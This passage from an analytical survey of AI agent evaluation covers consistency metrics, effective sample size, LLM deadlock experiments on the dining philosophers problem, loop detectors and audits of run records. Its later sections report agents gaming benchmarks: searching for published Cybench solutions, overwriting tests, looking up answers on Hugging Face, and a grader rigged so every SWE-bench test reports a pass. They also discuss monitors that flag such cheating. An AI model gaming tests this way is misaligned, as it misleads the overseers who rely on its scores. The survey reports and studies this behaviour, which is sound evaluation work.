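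The comparison between faults and rewording is uneven because the agents probably encountered few faults. The test selected 20% of tool calls to fail, but in the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls. Over ten calls, it would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault. Every run in the rewording test started from a reworded task. The high fault scores are evidence that agents cope with occasional brief faults, but not that they would cope with long ones, such as a booking database that stays down all afternoon.

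Models are also sensitive to rewording in plain question answering. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that 13 models on four datasets often changed their answers when only the phrasing changed, even with strict checks that the meaning stayed the same and no randomness in how the models chose their words.

### When different paths are harmless

One objection to measuring consistency is that variation often does no harm. A programmer may not care whether an agent edits the web page or the server code first, if both end up right. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can reach a goal in several ways may do better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let testers leave out the two path measures, though they note that varied sequences of actions are harder to audit and undo.

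Leaving the path measures out of the tracker's scores makes little difference to the findings. No agent's overall reliability changes by more than about 0.02. The objection also doesn't apply to outcomes in customer service, where two passengers with identical bookings should get the same decision.

More seriously, the order measure can't separate harmless variation from dangerous variation. Swapping the two look-ups gave a score of 0.33. If the agent instead skips the reservation look-up, as it did in the refund run from the first section, one deletion in three actions gives 0.67, so the dangerous change scores as more consistent than the harmless one. The mix measure ranks these two cases correctly, but an airline that cares about booking dates would do better to search its run records for the reservation look-up.

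### Simple questions in families of four

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) both repeats questions and makes small changes to them. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family was developed from one elementary question, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answer in a single turn without tools or a scaffold, so their errors can't be due to either.

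Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five gave the right answer in 96% to 98% of single attempts and solved 100% of the families when one success was enough (pass@k). When every attempt in a family had to succeed (pass^k), they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, each of these five models made at least one mistake in about 19 of the 136 families. Across all 18 models, the gap between pass@k and pass^k ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

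Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text and symbols, so longer reasoning might not do much for a customer who sends a photo of a damaged suitcase.

The design can also help locate the cause of an error. If a model fails one picture on every attempt and gets the other three right every time, something about that picture causes the failure. If its mistakes are scattered across all four, the model performs the skill unreliably.

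Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong, so the error rates don't apply to simple questions in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if reviewers thought such a failure would look absurd. This is a good way to find weak points, but a random sample of simple questions would probably produce fewer errors.

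### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 182

Rerunning or rewording a task adds less information than testing a new one, and testers can calculate how much less. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap between runs of the same task with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. A value of 1 means that every rerun has the same result as the first run, while a value of 0 means that all tasks are equally hard for the agent and a rerun is as informative as a new task.

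Suppose a test has n tasks with T runs each. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ the intraclass correlation. The variance of the average success rate is:

ρσ²/n + (1 − ρ)σ²/(nT)

More runs per task shrink only the second part. A test with N different tasks and one run of each would have a variance of σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the effective number of independent runs:

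N = nT / [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

With 100 tasks, ten runs each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. The table shows other designs with the same correlation.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Effective independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | Endless | Endless | 200 |
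| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents, they found 0.50 to 0.71. ShellBench's repeat figures for GPT-6 Astra imply about 0.63. With correlations in the GAIA range, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to between 126 and 268 independent runs.

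By the same calculation, the τ-bench half of the reliability study can establish little about airline requests in general. It has 26 tasks with five runs each, but if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those 130 runs provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones. For an agent with a 75% success rate, that leaves an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way.

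Correlation between runs also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. For an agent that passed all 1,000 runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate if the runs were independent, and roughly 1.6% if they were equivalent to 182 independent runs. But the correlation can't be estimated from such a test, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to count each of the 100 tasks once, which gives a bound of 3%.

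Mustahsan and colleagues also treat a higher intraclass correlation as a sign that an agent is more dependable, and advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the correlation rises with it. But this rule can fail. For example, an agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest has a correlation of 1. If an update gives it a 95% chance of passing each task, the correlation falls to 0, even though nearly every user would prefer the new version.

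Repeats are still the right way to learn about one particular task. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time would pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so five runs often miss the problem. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a protocol for data science tasks that repeats each prompt about 100 times, which would almost certainly reveal such a failure. Repeats in a single afternoon can't detect slower changes, such as an unannounced update to the model. *GardenBench* (2026) looks for these by sending the same prompts at the same time every day, and each full set of tests costs under $50.

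### Finding what drives a choice

Rewording a task or introducing tool faults shows whether an agent still succeeds after the change, but two agents can succeed equally often for different reasons. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, August 2026) compares a customer service agent that asks questions and works out a solution with one that immediately offers a full refund. Both could receive a rating of "satisfied" every time. This is another case of the non-identifiability problem. The ratings can't distinguish the two agents, so the tester needs a different kind of observation.

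They propose studying agents as scientists study animals and people, by changing the environment in controlled ways and recording how behaviour responds. A tester could give the two service agents a harder complaint and count the messages. If an agent's number hardly changes, it probably follows a fixed script.

In an earlier experiment, Cherep and other researchers applied this method to shopping. They placed software between the agent and a shopping website to alter individual details on the page, including prices, ratings and nudges (small cues that steer a choice). Because everything else stayed the same, they could attribute a different purchase to the altered detail. Agents reacted to all of these details far more strongly than human shoppers did. A test that recorded only whether the agent bought a suitable product could have missed this.

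Cherep and colleagues don't want to replace ordinary benchmarks, which work well when the score identifies what the tester cares about. The refund agent's score doesn't show whether the agent checks the booking date or relies on the customer's word. To find out, the airline could keep the conversation word for word the same and change the booking date in the database from ten hours ago to two days ago. An agent that checks the date should now refuse the refund, while one that relies on the customer's word will cancel the flight as before.

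The airline can run this test only because somebody thought to vary the booking date. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes didn't include database migrations, new tool versions or altered document layouts, all of which agents meet in use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim holds only for stated operating conditions and that its evidence expires when the model, data or tools change. Even with current evidence, an agent that handles every variation in wording, format and booking date may refund the wrong amount to a customer who paid half the fare with a voucher, if no tester varied the payment method.

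## Deadlocks and loops in controlled experiments

In the experiments described so far, one agent worked alone in each run. If the airline instead gives bookings to one agent and refunds to another, both can be good at their jobs and still deadlock, each waiting for the other to act. Testing them separately can't reveal this. Deadlock is easier to study than most failures because it has an exact definition. Researchers can build a situation that allows it, change one rule at a time and count how often the agents deadlock.

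### Five philosophers, five forks

Programmers met deadlock decades before language models, when several programs on one computer competed for the same printer or file. In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock:

- Only one agent at a time can use a resource (mutual exclusion).
- An agent keeps what it holds while it waits for more (hold and wait).
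- Nobody can take a resource from the agent that holds it (no preemption).
- The agents form a ring in which each waits for something the next one holds (circular wait).

The standard illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each must wait for the right fork, which a neighbour is holding. None of them can eat until someone puts a fork down.

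Removing any one of the four conditions for deadlock prevents it. For example, if one philosopher always reaches for the right fork first, that philosopher and the neighbour on the right compete for the same fork. The loser waits with empty hands, so one fork stays free and someone can eat.

### Other ways to get stuck

Agents can also stall in ways that look like deadlock from outside but have different causes.

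| Stall | At the table | In the refund case | Usual way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Everyone holds one fork and waits for the other | The booking agent waits for approval, and the refund agent waits for the cancellation | State check |
| Livelock | Everyone picks up a left fork, puts it down and tries again, in step | Two agents keep passing the case back to each other | Time limit, or a check for states that recur |
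| Mutual waiting | The forks are free, but everyone waits for someone else to start | Each agent expects the other to open the case | Time limit |
| Repeated step | One philosopher keeps reaching for a fork that is taken | One agent keeps asking for the same reservation number | Repetition count |

A state check looks at which resources each agent holds and which it is waiting for, and reports a deadlock if the waiting forms a ring. The answer is exact, but the check needs a full view of the resources, which a simulated table provides and agents exchanging emails usually don't. A time limit catches every kind of stall but also stops agents that are merely slow. A repetition count is easy to add to any scaffold but doesn't show whether a repeat served a purpose.

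Livelock is a practical concern for organisations that connect several agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) includes conversational loops among the communication failures that can disrupt a task.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, first released February 2026) turns Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle into a benchmark. All the philosophers at a table run on the same model. Each one knows only which forks it holds and whether the forks on either side are free. At each step it can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. A philosopher with both forks eats for one step and then puts them back.

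An episode lasts up to 30 steps and ends early if every philosopher holds exactly one fork. The agents have instructions to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share them fairly. In some conditions all the agents act at once, and in others they take turns and see the result of each move. The table gives deadlock rates for five philosophers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

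| Model | Episodes per condition | Acting at once | Acting at once, with one round of messages | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 65% | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 60% | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 93% | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 87% | 0% (0–11) |
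| Random choice of actions | 30 | 13.3% (5–30) | – | 0% (0–11) |

When agents acted simultaneously, four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than random play. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes, compared with 4 of 30 for random play, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random play does well because deadlock occurs only if all five philosophers hold one fork each, and agents that choose at random rarely reach that state.

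Language models often deadlock in the dining philosophers problem because they reason alike. In one episode with three philosophers, all run by GPT-5.2, each decided to follow a consistent order and picked up its right fork first. The classic ordering solution requires numbering the forks and always taking the lower-numbered one first. If all the philosophers take the fork on the same side, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbor to release the other.

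The deadlock rate measures how often the agents reach a deadlock, but they might not have stayed in it. The episode ends at that point, even though any philosopher could have released its fork on the next step. If five players had been acting at random, for example, there would have been about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) that at least one released its fork on that step.

Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 12 of 20 episodes even when the agents took turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to the model's tendency to wait by default. They expect instructions that discourage waiting to lower the rate, but this is untested.

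A group with a 0% deadlock rate can still do poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked when taking turns, but its five philosophers together averaged only about 1.7 meals per episode. The comparison between taking turns and acting simultaneously may also be uneven. Random play produced about a sixth as many meals per step with turn-taking, which suggests that a step in that condition is one agent's move rather than five. If so, the agents had far fewer chances to deadlock when taking turns.

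### From 90% to zero with the same model

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest deadlock rate, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari used it to test what would lower the rate. In all of these conditions, the agents act simultaneously.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock rate | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| Instructions without goals | 20 | 100% (84–100) | 0 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 87% (70–95) | 0.14 |
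| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% (70–97) | 0.27 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
| A rule on which fork to take first | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% (4–26) | 1.11 |

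Under the fork rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. At least one pair of neighbours therefore reaches for the same fork first, and whoever misses it waits without holding a fork. Each of the 20 episodes had 22 meals in 30 steps. Because nothing varied, the 20 episodes provide little more evidence than one. The main reason to expect no deadlock in the next episode is the logic of the rule, as long as the agents obey it.

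One round of messages had little effect, while three rounds removed every observed deadlock. Timing may explain this. With one round, agents send their messages along with their actions, so neighbours read them a step too late, whereas with three rounds they finish talking before anyone moves. A test with a single round before each move would show whether the timing or the extra messages matter more. Agents also don't always do what they announce; in the single-round test with GPT-5.2, only 29% of actions matched the stated intention.

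GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% with one round of messages, and the February version of the study concluded that communication can make deadlock worse. If messages had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one comparison in 40, and the full study makes five such comparisons. The evidence that one round of messages fails to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes deadlock worse.

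Doubling the group from five agents to ten cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, and group size alone could explain most of this drop. Suppose five agents have a 7.4% chance of deadlocking at each of 30 steps, which gives a 90% chance over an episode. If the agents act independently, ten have a chance of 0.074², or about 0.5%, per step and about 15% over an episode. If they always reasoned identically, ten agents would deadlock as often as five.

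A smaller table has the opposite effect. With three philosophers, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes and random play in roughly 60%. The later version of the study drops this condition because it barely separates good strategies from bad ones. A deadlock rate is therefore hard to interpret without the group size and a random baseline.

### Whether the protocol decides

Both the protocol (the rules for who acts, talks and takes what) and the model affect how often agents deadlock. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, since Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes when everyone acted at once and in none with turn-taking. But GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes under the same simultaneous rules, and the two models' intervals don't overlap. With turn-taking, Claude Opus 4.5 usually deadlocked. The fixes for Gemini 2.5 Flash might also work less well for a model that tends to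 wait.

Later models also differ. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) ran a related experiment in June, described in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. The agents took turns in a shuffled order, with five turns each per episode. Eating was now a separate action, so a meal took at least three turns. The table covers 30 episodes per model with five philosophers. The reward is a combined score that Hasan and BusiReddyGari also used to train a model.

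| Model | Deadlock rate | Meals per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Every model sometimes deadlocked, even though the agents took turns. OpenAI's model had the lowest deadlock rates in DPBench but one of the highest here, while Anthropic's and xAI's models improved. Because both the models and the rules changed, the data can't show which caused the change in ranking. The same two researchers ran both experiments, so the second isn't an independent replication.

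A low deadlock rate is a good result only if the agents also get their work done. The reward gives one point for an episode without deadlock, adds a little for meals, and subtracts a little for unequal meals and idle turns. Mistral-Small's philosophers never ate, but it scored 0.83 because it avoided deadlock in 83% of episodes and had few idle turns. Another model scored 1.0 because the software couldn't read any of its tool calls, so none of its philosophers ever picked up a fork.

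*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on protocols, from a larger experiment with more realistic tasks. In its 48 tasks, which include software builds, drug discovery and the dining philosophers, several agents share resources. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol for each task. A model checker, a program that works through every state a protocol can reach, then searched the protocol for deadlocks and other faults. If it found a fault, it returned the exact sequence of steps that led there, and Claude repaired the protocol.

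Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the rest passed within four repairs. All three dining philosophers tasks, with up to seven philosophers, passed on the first attempt because Claude made the agents take forks in a fixed order. Most of the faults in other tasks were deadlocks, for example when a coordinating agent finished before another agent had resent a failed message.

This kind of check covers every order of events within set limits, including orders that might never occur in thousands of test runs. However, it covers only the written protocol, which the agents may not follow. Xia and colleagues therefore ran the tasks with agents based on GPT-5 mini in four set-ups, with 432 runs in each.

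| Set-up | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Runs meeting every objective |
|---|---|---|
| Software handles all shared resources and messages for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Checked protocol, and software blocks messages and resource requests outside it | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Checked protocol in the agents' instructions only | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Shared chat room without a protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |

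The stall rate varied about sevenfold between set-ups that used the same model. The remaining stalls in the second row occurred because agents took permitted steps in the wrong order. The set-up with the fewest stalls wasn't the most successful, because its agents couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

When Xia and colleagues switched to the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met also fell, by about 15 percentage points in the two set-ups with strict enforcement and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. A good protocol therefore reduces the model's effect on the results but doesn't eliminate it. If the airline changes the model behind its booking and refund agents, it should repeat its deadlock tests even if the protocol stays the same.

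### Spotting stuck robots by their movements

A model checker needs a written protocol, but agents can also get stuck when they have no such protocol. In multi-agent path finding, a program steers many robots across a grid to separate goals without collisions, and the robots often block each other in narrow aisles. *LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to detect these deadlocks from the robots' movements.

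The system simulates the next 16 steps and selects the robots that never reach their goals, along with those nearby. The language model reads the positions over the first four steps and marks robots that stand still or wander. It then groups stuck robots that are close together and chooses either to have the robot furthest from its goal go first while the others give way, or to have the whole group spread out.

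On a warehouse map with 64 robots, a steering program called DHC solved 1% of the test cases on its own and 83% with the added system. The success rates of two other programs rose from 14% to 74% and from 6% to 68%. With only four robots, all three programs solved at least 99% of the cases without the added system, so there was little room for improvement.

Seo and colleagues infer that many of the original failures were deadlocks. Their alarm doesn't establish this, since a robot that stands still may be in a deadlock or merely waiting, and one that wanders may be in a livelock. The remedies also use a separate planning method, which might help with other problems. Success rates don't show how often the alarm was right, but a false alarm does little harm here because the robots only make a detour.

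### When a loop alarm misfires

False alarms do more harm if they end the run, as they might with a simple loop detector that stops an agent after a repeated step. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 records of runs in which single agents looked for the causes of faults in computer systems. Repeated steps appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, repeated steps were more common in Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs (71%) than in its failed ones (59%).

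Suppose that 75 of 100 Gemini 3 Flash runs would succeed. An alarm that ended a run at the first repeated step would stop about 53 of those 75 but only about 15 of the 25 that would fail, so it would do worse than ending runs at random.

The two studies explain the repeats differently. Sebin and colleagues point out that an engineer may need to check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering, and that Gemini 3 Flash may sometimes fail because it checks too little. Jha and colleagues found that in most repeated tool calls, the agent was retrying a failed call without correcting it, and saw no evidence of useful re-checking. Both explanations fit the overlap between successful and failed runs, since a wasted call takes time but needn't prevent the right answer.

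Sebin and colleagues still recommend loop detectors, and a more selective one could avoid many false alarms. It could count only calls that repeat the same inputs and return the same error, and reset the count whenever something changes. An airline agent that asks again for a reservation number after the customer mistypes it would not trigger the alarm, but one that keeps submitting the mistyped number would.

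## What the records of runs reveal

A loop detector searches a run record for one predefined pattern. People who read whole records can also find failures that nobody anticipated, passes that the agent didn't earn, and failures that weren't its fault. But reading is slow, and the ShellBench tests alone produced 53,100 runs, so researchers usually have a language model do most of the reading and then check its work.

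### From a question to a count

Suppose the airline has 1,000 run records and wants to know how often customers talk its agent into forbidden refunds. Following the advice of Kirgis and colleagues, it would take these steps:

1. Define the question. "Why did the agent fail?" is too vague to count.
2. Choose the runs and make sure the records are complete. Without the policy text, nobody can tell whether a refund broke the policy.
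3. Write the categories. Deadlock has an exact definition, but most failures need a written rule. For this question, the policy must clearly forbid the request, the customer must push for an exception, and the agent must then grant it. A forbidden refund without any pressure is a different error.
4. Label the records, by hand or with a model.
5. Compare the labels with people's labels on records that played no part in writing the rule.
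6. Compare passed and failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, cheating hardly raises the score.

The fifth step needs a measure of agreement. Two reviewers who each flag half the records at random will agree on about half of them, so raw agreement can mislead. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means full agreement.

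When a behaviour is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If agents cheat in 20 of 1,000 runs, a model that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs will produce 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. Human review removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cases that the model missed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its monitor on known examples of cheating and still treats the rates of cheating it reports as lower bounds.

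### Faulty tasks in the airline test

Kirgis and colleagues used records from 13 models to study τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They looked first for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where stronger models did worse than weaker ones, because a fault in the task can cause either pattern. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the records, and checked each task by hand.

Of the 25 tasks with errors or ambiguities, nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer unclear instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. In one task, the answer in the key was to cancel a flight without the health or weather reason that the policy required, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed.

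The average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%. Including the faulty tasks made the agents' measured consistency nearly half lower than it was on the sound tasks alone.

The 40.0% is not quite a corrected score, because the search began with tasks that agents failed, and dropping such tasks raises any average. The two models also had instructions to skip every run marked as a pass, so they could not find runs that were wrongly passed. Repairing the 25 tasks and running them again would give a fairer estimate than dropping them.

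A team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks separately. The table compares the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged with the findings of the Amazon team and the two models. The kappa values are calculated from their published counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Agreement on all 50 tasks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 82% | 0.64 |
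| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% | 0.44 |

The models found nearly all the faults, but one also flagged 9 tasks that the researchers considered sound, and the other flagged 12. They are therefore better at drawing up a shortlist than at giving a final count. Even the two human teams disagreed about 9 tasks, so the figure of 25 depends partly on judgement.

### Scores that are too high or too low

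Records from other benchmarks show that scores can be too high or too low. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an audit of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which found that some agents had searched for published solutions or overwritten the tests. NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where a fault in the test lowered the score.

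| What happened | Effect on the score | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents searched for Cybench solutions or overwrote tests | Too high | 16 of 464 successful runs | *Every Model Cheats* |
| Models found answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks | Too high | Blocking the site cut performance by about 15% | NIST |
| A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of software tasks | Too low | About 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kirgis and colleagues |
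| CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers | Too low | About 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 | Kirgis and colleagues |
| A hacking test lacked some Python packages | Too low | Installing them raised performance by 10% | Kirgis and colleagues |

Refusals also lower scores. In one hacking test, some models refused the task and others stopped working on it. The test counted both as failures, although neither shows that the model lacked the skill.

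Scoring errors lower the score of a model that often refuses and raise the score of one that searches for answers, so they don't reliably cancel out. Testers who read only the failures will mostly find reasons to raise a score, and reading only the passes has the opposite effect.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software projects, shows how such problems can make a benchmark less useful. NIST reports that users found agents searching a project's stored history for information about later versions of the code. According to *Every Model Cheats*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100% by making every test report a pass. This result shows that the grader could be cheated, but not that ordinary agents cheated this way. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value.

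Testers can hide a project's later history and repeat their runs. But unless somebody kept the records of the original run, they can't find out whether the agent looked up the fix when it earned an old score.

### Catalogues of failure modes

Many researchers use run records to list recurring ways that agents fail. The best-known list for multi-agent systems is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. It covers about 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. The modes include withholding information that another agent needs and ignoring another agent's input.

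*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a later catalogue that concentrates on discussions between agents. Groups of typically three to seven agents debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, or wrote code together. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those took more than one round. A language model summarised each of these 3,211 runs, proposed labels for what had gone wrong, and helped to sort the labels into categories.

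Nearly 95% of the failed runs involved a failure to recover from an error, and 83% involved a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early. The 95% figure is less informative than it looks, because if a debate contains an error and ends with the wrong answer, the group has almost by definition failed to recover.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91% of them. The comparison shows which errors might matter:

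| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Poor use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in the failures and the successes, so someone who read only the failures might have blamed it. The large gaps in the last two rows may be somewhat exaggerated, because the model that labelled the failed runs had instructions that assumed a failure, while the one that labelled the successes wasn't told the outcome.

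### What a saturation curve leaves out

A catalogue is more useful for prediction if it is nearly complete. To see how quickly categories turn up, Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their 3,211 failed runs and counted how many of the catalogue's categories each sample contained. The counts form a saturation curve, which flattens as additional runs add fewer new categories.

Fifty runs were enough to find all six broad categories. The 26 fine categories took longer:

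| Failed runs sampled | Fine categories found | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 0.2 |
| 3,211 | 100% | 0 |

The curve has to reach 100% because the list of categories came from the same 3,211 runs. It shows how many runs it takes to rediscover the listed categories, but not how many failure modes the list is missing.

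The quick result for the broad categories is also mostly due to how common they are. The researchers chose the six categories before sorting the labels, and even the rarest appears in 14% of the failed runs, so a sample of 50 would miss it only about once in 2,000 tries. By contrast, only 14 of the 3,211 runs have the label for misreading a tool's output, so a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 20% of the time.

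At the far end of the curve, at 2,000 runs, the ten random samples missed two categories between them. A category with 14 runs would be absent from such a sample only about once in a million tries, so at least one category must have appeared in just a few runs. A slightly smaller study might have missed that category, and a slightly larger one might have found others.

By the rule of three, a failure mode absent from 3,211 independent failed runs could still occur in up to roughly 0.09% of such failures. A service with 100,000 failed conversations a year might see up to 93 cases of it. The true limit is higher because many of the runs used the same questions with different groups of agents, so they were not fully independent.

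A separate check by people is better evidence of what the catalogue lacks. Three annotators described the errors in each of 200 failed runs without seeing the catalogue. Of those errors, 6.6% fitted none of the fine categories and 1.9% fitted none of the broad ones, even though the curve for the broad categories is flat after 50 runs.

All of this applies only to similar debates. Pitre and colleagues note that their runs don't represent long tasks in which agents work mainly through files and tools. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had models write a separate catalogue for each of six domains. The average overlap between two catalogues was 0.14, measured as the number of shared categories divided by the number of distinct categories across the two. Two catalogues of 20 categories with five in common would have that overlap.

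Some of the difference comes from the method itself, which requires a group of failures specific to each domain. But an airline that relies on a catalogue of coding failures will probably miss some failures involving fares and refunds, even if the catalogue's saturation curve was flat.

### When judges disagree

Catalogues also report how common each failure mode is, and those figures depend on who assigns the labels. In *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three language models judged the same final answers from multi-agent systems, using the same correct answers and list of failure types. They often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed on the type of failure. When a system replied that its tools couldn't answer the question, one judge labelled this an empty answer and another a wrong fact.

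Empty answers suggest the system gives up too easily, while wrong facts suggest it needs better sources. In MAESTRO's overall results, wrong facts make up 28% of failures and empty answers 16%, but a different judge could change which problem looks more urgent to someone trying to fix the system.

Judges also need the right information. Ma and colleagues describe a system that kept producing the correct answer but never stopped reviewing it, so the run timed out. A judge that saw only the text could count this as a success.

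Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, measured how well models assign MAST's 14 failure-mode labels to 851 runs. They averaged the F1 score across the labels. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The scores ranged from 0.13 for a small model to 0.40 for a larger one that also received information about how the agents were connected.

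Pitre and colleagues report a much higher F1 score, 0.84, for their own fine-grained labels. They calculated it over all labels together, so common failures affect it most, whereas Liu and colleagues weighted rare and common failure modes equally. Pitre and colleagues also used reference labels that people had agreed on, while MAST used a model to label runs at scale, so some of the errors counted in Liu and colleagues' test may be mistakes in the reference labels.

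One objection to this kind of analysis is that it replaces an unreliable score with an unreliable judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a record for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task. The evidence supports them when the question is narrow and a person checks the answers, as in the airline study. The evidence is weaker for sorting failures into many overlapping categories, so a ranking of the airline's most common failure modes is provisional until people have labelled a sample.

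### Two measures of cheating

Cheating is a narrower question, but two recent measures still give very different rates. In *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work but includes a planted way to avoid it. In one task, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's hidden data point to a file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the clue, but trying to open the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The overall rate is the average over ten task categories.

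The security company Gray Swan (2026) released its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. The tracker's test of cheating looks for agents that exploit weaknesses in a goal or a grader to get a good result without doing the intended task. It covers 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Four models appear in the published results of both:

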